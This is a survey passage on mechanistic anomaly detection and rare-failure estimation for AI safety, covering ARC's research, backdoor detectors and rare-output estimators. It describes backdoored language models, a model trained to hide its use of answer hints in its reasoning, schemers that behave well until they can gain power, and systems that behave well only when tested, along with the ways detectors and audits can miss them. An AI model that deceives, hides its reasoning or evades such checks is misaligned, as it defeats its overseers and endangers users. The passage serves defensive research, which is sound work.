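Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, suspected that detectors could succeed on such models using only the character's name. They therefore used 16 names for characters who answer correctly, like "Alice", and 16 for characters who use a faulty rule, like "Bob". The trusted data were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test data were hard questions with 12 other names of each kind. This made detection harder on most datasets, often much harder.

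They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on arithmetic and on questions about topics such as city populations, science and the sentiment of a text. The detectors used several kinds of features:

- the model's activations, or the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in them
- the estimated effect of ablating each attention head on the choice between "yes" and "no"
- the estimated effect of similar ablations on a probe trained to predict the model's answer

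One scoring rule was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the trusted average, relative to how much the trusted features vary in that direction. Another was the local outlier factor, which checks whether an input lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours. A third rule counted an input's autoencoder features that never appeared on trusted data.

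Among detectors that saw only trusted data in advance, the best average AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test data reached 0.94 and 0.79. A probe trained on common misconceptions reached only 0.64 on Mistral, and measuring how easily rephrasing changed the answers was no better than chance. The averages hide large differences between datasets:

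| Dataset | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | – | – |

The "best detector" columns overstate likely performance, because picking the best detector in advance would require examples of anomalies. The table omits Llama's score on science questions because Llama hadn't learned to answer them differently for the two kinds of character, so there was nothing to detect. Llama had learned to answer differently on populations and sentiment, but detection still largely failed there.

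The science questions also show how harmless novelty can interfere with a detector. By accident, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Every test input therefore differed from the trusted data, whether or not the model was using a faulty rule. The population questions had a similar imbalance, but detectors for Mistral still worked well on them.

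The detectors worked about as well on questions where the two kinds of character give the same answer as on questions where they differ. With activations and the local outlier factor on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.84 when the answers agreed and 0.81 when they differed. This is encouraging, because comparing outputs alone would not distinguish the characters when their answers agree.

Using several detectors might not help much. The AUROCs of the two scoring rules for Mistral's activations correlated at 0.97 across datasets and layers, so the rules tended to fail in the same places. The AUROCs of a detector based on activations and one based on ablation effects correlated at only 0.60, but simply combining these features didn't improve the results. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors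 and better ways to evaluate them.

An AUROC doesn't directly show whether a detector meets the limits on false alarms. For a rough estimate, we can assume that the scores of ordinary and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of the same width. If the threshold allows false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary inputs, the detector catches about 5% of anomalies at an AUROC of 0.85, 19% at 0.94, 43% at 0.98 and 90% at 0.999. Small differences near the top of the scale therefore matter when anomalies are rare.

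### Using trusted examples as the explanation

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) came closer to perfect scores with a method that doesn't use activations. They make many small changes to a model's weights and record how the loss changes on each trusted input. They also record how well each changed model predicts the original model's output on the input being tested. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. A low average correlation with the trusted inputs therefore suggests an anomaly.

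In the adder, a small change to the weight on c alters the output on nearly every input, but not on 7, 7, 7, where the flag sets the output to 0 regardless of the sum. The method would therefore detect T even though nobody has written an explanation that omits it.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on language models with backdoors, hidden rules that make a model misbehave when the input contains a certain trigger. When the trigger was a fixed tag, the method's AUROC was at least 0.999 for Gemma 2 2B and between 0.987 and 0.992 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a harder case, Gemma gave a hostile reply if the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. The method's AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.76 for the best other detector that used activations. The scores cover only inputs on which the backdoor worked as intended, and a planted backdoor may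 be easier to separate from normal behaviour than a mechanism that arises by itself in training.

The trusted inputs serve as the explanation here, so an anomaly among them should have the same effect as adding T to the explanation of the adder. In practice, performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted inputs contained the trigger. The method averages over all trusted inputs, which limits the influence of a few bad ones.

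Keenan and colleagues suggest that users could set the threshold to allow a false-alarm rate of, say, 5% on trusted data. With one anomaly in 1,000 inputs, at most 2% of the flags would be real. They also propose using a detector that needs less compute first, then checking its flags with their own method. If each has a false-alarm rate of 5% and their false alarms are independent, both flag only 0.25% of ordinary inputs. As many as 29% of the remaining flags could then be real. The gain disappears if both methods raise false alarms on the same inputs.

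The method can also pick out unfamiliar inputs that involve no hidden rule. For a backdoored image classifier, photographs from a different dataset formed their own groups, far from the ordinary images. This is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it could cause false alarms for someone who wants to flag only harmful behaviour.

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar use an explanation more directly. They trained a language model to exploit hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions while inventing plausible reasoning that never mentions the hints. Its accuracy was 98% with hints and 38% without. They then used cross-layer transcoders trained on the original model as anomaly detectors for the altered one. This follows the principle that the explanation should cover only normal processing, since new transcoders fitted to the altered model could include the hidden mechanism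 in the explanation.

Training or an attacker might also shape a model to look normal to a particular detector.

### Matolcsi's objections

In 2025, ARC announced a series of posts in which its former researcher David Matolcsi examined obstacles to its plans. One of his objections was that harmless but unfamiliar events are likely to cause false alarms. Suppose that a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI protects the diamond with a swarm of its own. Nothing like this occurred in the trusted data. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any method would treat this defence as normal but still flag tampering with the cameras. He expected false alarms even when a robber used an unfamiliar type of drill, while others at ARC expected them only in stranger cases. He added that such disagreements are hard to settle without a working algorithm.

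ARC had raised the same problem in 2022. If the trusted data contains no attempts to steal the diamond, a clever defence against a thief is also an unusual reason for the diamond to appear safe. A commenter, Vaniver, thought that most important uses of AI, such as finding a new cure for cancer, raise this problem. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, that they are healthy, but they may be healthy for any reason.

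ARC's proposed solution uses two sensors, a camera and a plate that weighs the diamond. In an example from Filan's interview with Xu, a diamond is present half the time, and each sensor reports a diamond half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report a diamond a quarter of the time, but they do so half the time because they respond to the same diamond. An explanation of the trusted data must include this common cause.

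Both sensors can also fail at once. If each fails independently 1% of the time, both fail together 0.01% of the time, so with ε at 0.1% a sub-explanation can leave out these joint failures. When a thief tampers with both sensors, this sub-explanation accounts for each reading separately but not for their agreement, so the method flags the input. A clever defence keeps the diamond in place, so the diamond's presence, the common cause of both readings, still explains why they agree.

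A related idea is that half-finished tampering gives an inconsistent picture. If one removes half of an honest AI's actions, the diamond may disappear, but the sensors should still agree. If one removes half of the actions that tamper with the sensors, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. Matolcsi thought this was clever but gave several reasons why it might fail:

- The number of ways to remove some of the actions grows exponentially.
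- An AI could hire people to do all the tampering, so that removing the single action of hiring them leaves no inconsistency.
- An honest AI might defend every camera against a thief. Removing half of its actions would leave some cameras exposed and produce an inconsistent picture, so the method would flag the honest AI.

He also didn't see how ARC's explanations would help carry out the removals, and he knew of no solution to the problem of the thief who attacks the cameras.

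Another of his objections is about schemers, models that behave well only until they can gain power. He suggested that a schemer always does whatever is most useful for gaining power, so it is acting for its usual reason even when it betrays its users. A narrow definition of "the usual reason" would cause many false alarms, while a broad one would include the betrayal. A schemer might also have committed small acts of sabotage in training, so betrayal wouldn't be entirely new.

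Christiano's earlier reply to Varma partly answers this. "The model does whatever gains power" and "the model tells the truth" both fit the trusted data, but only the second fails when the model betrays its users. ARC's method looks for the sub-explanation that accounts for the least, so it would use the second and flag the betrayal. But it can also rely on anything else that never varied in the trusted data, such as the absence of robot swarms, and flag any change. The same step therefore causes the false alarms in Matolcsi's first objection. It also doesn't help if sabotage was already more common than ε.

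Matolcsi was also doubtful about an easier version of the problem, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answers and the detector only has to flag when a faster model departs from them. The slow model might play chess by searching every possible continuation, while the fast one relies on learned judgement. He couldn't imagine how to match the two models' parts, even though the models often choose the same moves.

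In a reply, ARC agreed that false alarms were among the most serious objections. It defended the research mainly by arguing that a formal way of explaining neural networks would probably be useful for something even if the plans for anomaly detection changed.

### ARC's position in 2026

By 2026, ARC listed anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan and described it as "mostly on the back burner". According to the same overview, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting high scores in unintended ways) if it worked, but nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Many at ARC remained optimistic, but they were working first on why models get low loss at all, and on using explanations to estimate how often a model fails.

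Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He wrote that it now aims to explain everything a network computes. Such an explanation of the adder would include T and have no error on 7, 7, 7. To detect anomalies, ARC would still need a way to decide which mechanisms to leave out.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC had recently spent little time on using explanations to separate the causes of good behaviour, because he expected the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thought that if the plan was going to fail, there was a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

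## Rare failures and inputs outside the test data

A score measured in advance describes only the test data, so even a perfect score does not rule out a dangerous exception on other inputs. Anomaly detection checks each input as it arrives and can therefore flag situations that nobody tested.

Suppose a very capable AI system acts as a helpful assistant except in situations where it could seize power. If the test data contain no such situation, the explanation "it acts as a helpful assistant" accounts for 100% of the loss, but anyone who relies on the system is still in danger. (Running the explanation in place of the system would avoid this danger.) To rule out such failures, an explanation would have to account for nearly all the loss on the inputs that matter, and nobody knows in advance which inputs those are.

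This objection was originally that the share of loss explained is a bad metric for interpretability. The later, narrower version is that the metric is good for tracking researchers' progress but isn't enough for guarantees or for reliably detecting a misaligned system.

One reply was that researchers could get the warning from the explanation instead of the score. They could read the explanation and find the part that checks whether the system can seize power, or use it for anomaly detection. Another commenter argued that it is hard to get a very high score without understanding the system. If people could explain 99.9% of the loss in terms they understood, and confirmed this with a test like causal scrubbing, they would probably know almost everything interesting that training had put into the network. In most accounts of deception, the system reasons about its situation on a sizeable share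 of inputs, so the explanation would have to cover that reasoning. The commenter conceded that the unexplained 0.1% could still be fatal, and that someone might have planted a backdoor.

The adder shows a gap in the second reply. It computes its flag T on every input, yet an explanation without T recovers 100.0001% of the loss. Similarly, if a deceptive system decided to behave well on every test input, the loss would not show that an explanation had left out that decision.

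### From an average to a tail

An explanation with an average error of 0.01 may be off by 0.01 on every input, which is probably harmless. Or it may be off by 10 on one input in 1,000 and exact on the rest, which makes 1,000 failures of size 10 in a million uses.

The average error limits how common large errors can be. If errors are never negative and average μ, the share of inputs with an error of at least β is at most μ/β, because otherwise those inputs alone would push the average above μ. With μ = 0.01 and β = 10, the limit is one in 1,000, so the example is the worst case. Guaranteeing an average of at most one such failure per million uses would require an average error of 0.00001 or less. The share of loss recovered doesn't provide this limit, since improvements on some inputs can cancel failures on others.

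Measuring such a small probability directly also requires a different standard of accuracy. If a failure has a probability of one in a million, an estimate of zero is off by only one in a million. An estimate of three in a million is off by twice as much but is far more useful to someone who will run the system a million times. Estimates should therefore be judged by their ratio to the true probability.

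By this standard, random sampling does badly. With N samples and a true probability p, the typical relative error is about

1 / √(Np)

Always guessing zero has a relative error of exactly 1, so sampling is better only if the number of samples, N, is larger than 1/p, where p is the probability being estimated. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about 10% takes 100 million samples.

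### Estimating what sampling cannot reach

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that need fewer runs. The task was to estimate how often a given token (a word or piece of a word) would be a model's top prediction. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters and sequences of unrelated English words.

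To estimate the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero. The reference values are rough at the bottom of this range, where a token came up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

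Two of their four methods use importance sampling. This draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x and q(x) is the new one, each input that produces the rare output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For the adder, one could draw each digit so that 7 comes up half the time. The input 7, 7, 7 then appears in one run out of eight, and each appearance counts as 0.001/0.125 = 0.008. The average over all runs is 0.001, the correct probability.

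One of these methods adjusts the probability of each input token separately, using gradients to estimate which tokens make the target more likely. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. Both have to find inputs that produce the rare output.

Wu and Hilton's other two methods, which they call activation extrapolation, don't need to find such an input. The first, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's last activations on n random inputs. It splits each activation into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the remainder, and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part gives n² artificial activations, or about 4.3 billion from about 65,000 runs. The second method, which is the simplest, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's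 logit and the highest logit.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The bell curve method was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token, the baseline that stood in for ordinary sampling. Among the importance sampling methods, separate adjustments worked better on smaller models and the random walk on larger ones.

Wu and Hilton were still interested in activation extrapolation because one could train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure, and this could reduce even failures that nobody has found. With importance sampling, the same training amounts to finding failures and training on them, which developers already do.

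### The cost of guessing too low

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate by the ratio r of the true probability to the estimated one:

r − ln r − 1

A correct estimate scores 0, and lower is better. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, one ten times too low scores 6.7, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Several methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities.

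Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. They designed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

They also introduced a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies them, moves the copies at random, and repeats. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the estimate. If half are kept each time, 20 stages reach an event with a probability of about one in a million.

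On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the best method depended on the penalties for underestimates and overestimates. When the penalties were about equal, the new method beat importance sampling and quadratic logit decomposition on the one- and four-layer models, and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, quadratic logit decomposition beat the new method because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Importance sampling often returned zero for those tokens.

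Someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer a method that tends to overestimate their probability, but such a method can still underestimate it. The new method also draws its activations from a fitted distribution instead of the real one. For hexadecimal strings, Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. A fitted distribution can therefore describe typical activations well and still give badly wrong probabilities for rare outputs.

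### Using structure instead of samples

ARC hopes to estimate rare failures from an explanation of the whole network. Its example is a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, but about 3 million runs are enough for a rough estimate of the three conditions' separate probabilities. The adder's flag has the same form, since T is 1 only if all three digits are 7. An explanation that includes these checks gives the correct probability, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, without running the network, whereas one that omits T gives zero.

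The calculation depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose a hidden cause occurs once in ten million runs and makes all three hold at once. It would account for only about a tenth of the cases in which each condition holds, so tests of single conditions could easily miss it. But it would raise the probability of a catastrophe to about 10⁻⁷, which is 100 billion times the estimate.

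In 2025, ARC set itself a more precise goal, the matching sampling principle. Every network should have an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC also requires the same explanation to work for a question chosen at random from many related ones, because otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer.

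The algorithm must also be "mechanistic". ARC hasn't formally defined the word, but it mainly means that the algorithm may not extrapolate from the inputs it has examined to the rest. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic algorithm counts those 100 inputs as 1 and keeps its estimate of 0 for all the others until someone supplies a reason to change it. This caution makes sense for a system that may behave well only when tested. But if the network does output 1 everywhere, the algorithm's estimate will be badly wrong until someone finds out why it does.

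### Results on random networks

ARC's best results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* reports results for networks with 256 neurons per layer. With the same amount of computation as sampling, the best versions of its algorithm had about 1,000 times less squared error for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for four.

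The paper also estimated how often a value in the last hidden layer exceeds a high threshold. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. For events with a probability of about two in a million, its relative error was below 30%. Sampling with the same computation would have a relative error of about 1,000% by the formula above, compared with 100% for always guessing zero. The algorithm outperformed every alternative tested down to probabilities of about two in 100 million.

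However, the algorithm has trouble with depth, and its most detailed versions did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest to improve on its methods. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used networks with 32 layers, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to networks with 16 layers and four times as many neurons per layer, to make ARC's approach more competitive. When ARC announced the contest, it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. The first phase's results don't support that expectation, but they don't refute it either, since better algorithms may exist.

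Learned weights are a further obstacle. ARC acknowledges that estimating the behaviour of trained networks without sampling is difficult even when they are tiny. In 2025, it reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second is trained, but it had not fully solved even that case. Researchers have also used the algorithm for random networks to train one small network to imitate another. This worked but was slightly less efficient than the usual method, and they suspect the algorithm's guarantees no longer apply once training has changed the weights.

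### When the inputs change

A failure too rare to appear in testing can still matter, because users may run a system far more often than its developers did or give it different inputs. If no input is more than w times as common in use as in testing, no failure is either. For example, if w is 1,000, a failure with a probability of one in a billion in testing has a probability of at most one in a million in use. This limit does not apply if an attacker searches for the failure, or if its probability in the test data was zero.

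Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give every input that might occur in deployment at least a tiny probability, then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic on inputs from it. This could reveal a model that behaves well only during training, without anyone having to guess which inputs would trigger its bad behavior. The probabilities might be extraordinarily small, so the method would need a low relative error at probabilities far below those in the experiments. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that the model never meets it by accident on the distribution's many meaningless inputs.

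Explanations can fail on new inputs even if the network does not. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on balanced parentheses and on code completion, then simplified the models' internal representations by removing dimensions or grouping similar activations. The simplified models matched the originals closely on familiar data but less closely on data that tested generalisation. They sometimes failed on new data that the originals handled correctly, and sometimes did better than the originals. Better performance also counts as a departure from the network, because the explanation no longer predicts what the network does.

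More recent tests give mixed evidence. The copying circuits of Makou and colleagues carried over between prompts with rare words and prompts with common words, but newly sampled inputs did not reveal that the algorithm Sutter, Minder and colleagues had aligned with a trained network was wrong. In each of these tests, the researchers chose in advance how the inputs would change. The explanation of the adder that leaves out T would pass almost any test of this kind, because few would happen to include the input 7, 7, 7.

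### Does matching the structure help?

The adder gives some support to Jenner's hypothesis that matching a network's internal structure is the most practical way to predict its outputs across many inputs. If 7, 7, 7 is missing from the test data, an explanation that treats T as always 0 and one that describes the three checks that set T both predict the output exactly on the other 999 inputs. Only the one that describes the checks also correctly predicts the output on 7, 7, 7.

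However, this advantage comes from describing a mechanism that has no effect on any test input, and most methods in this field would remove it. Jenner himself wanted explanations to be as small as possible, and leaving out the checks makes them smaller. To predict behaviour on new inputs, an explanation would have to keep parts of the network that seem useless on the test inputs.

Christiano expects a similar benefit from explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, he argues that anyone who knew why a model's predictions are good on the training data could predict when they will get worse, as they would if the model told the truth only when it believed it was in training. He thinks it very likely that all such behaviour has an explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour. Jenner's hypothesis is about what is practical,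 so it depends on this second claim.

The evidence so far is mostly indirect. Methods that use structure clearly beat sampling on shallow random networks, but not on the deep ones in the contest. On small trained transformers, whether searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations does better depends on the score used. Even there, the extrapolation uses only the network's last activations and doesn't match its intermediate steps.

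An explanation doesn't need to match every computation in detail. Wu and Hilton mention a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate if the output is treated as random. The hypothesis remains plausible for networks with a lot of learned structure, but these experiments don't test it on a trained language model whose inputs change.

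### What audits and safety arguments need

An audit for hidden goals might ask, as ARC does, whether there are unusual situations in which a system would undermine human control. Running the system on a huge number of inputs may not answer this, since a highly intelligent system might recognise the test situations. An explanation used for such an audit must include every mechanism that could matter, however rarely it acts. It could still be useful if it were off by a few percent on every ordinary output, but not if it left out the mechanism the auditor is looking for, even if it had no error on ordinary inputs. The adder's explanation without T fails completely for this purpose, despite its interchange intervention accuracy of 99.9%.

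A safety argument also needs an upper limit on how often a catastrophic failure will occur. In 2026, an ARC researcher described a plan to watch a model during training, record structure as it appears, and use this record to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. ARC would then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Watching the training matters because, in principle, someone could scramble a finished network so thoroughly that its weights reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

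The plan is to learn from samples what inputs people send, but not how the model responds to them. The researcher's reason is that training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the inputs this way.

Any error in the explanation becomes more serious once a model is trained against the estimate. Training can lower the estimate by removing failures, or by moving them to where the explanation is wrong. An estimator that was accurate before such training may therefore greatly underestimate failures afterwards, which is why ARC wants one that stays accurate. The same researcher wrote that ARC didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into better estimates.

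Even a good estimate of a failure's probability isn't an upper limit on it. An estimator that may be off by one in a million can't show that the probability is below one in a billion. Proofs give upper limits, but so far these are tight enough to be useful only for small networks, such as the aircraft collision networks that Xiang and Shao studied.
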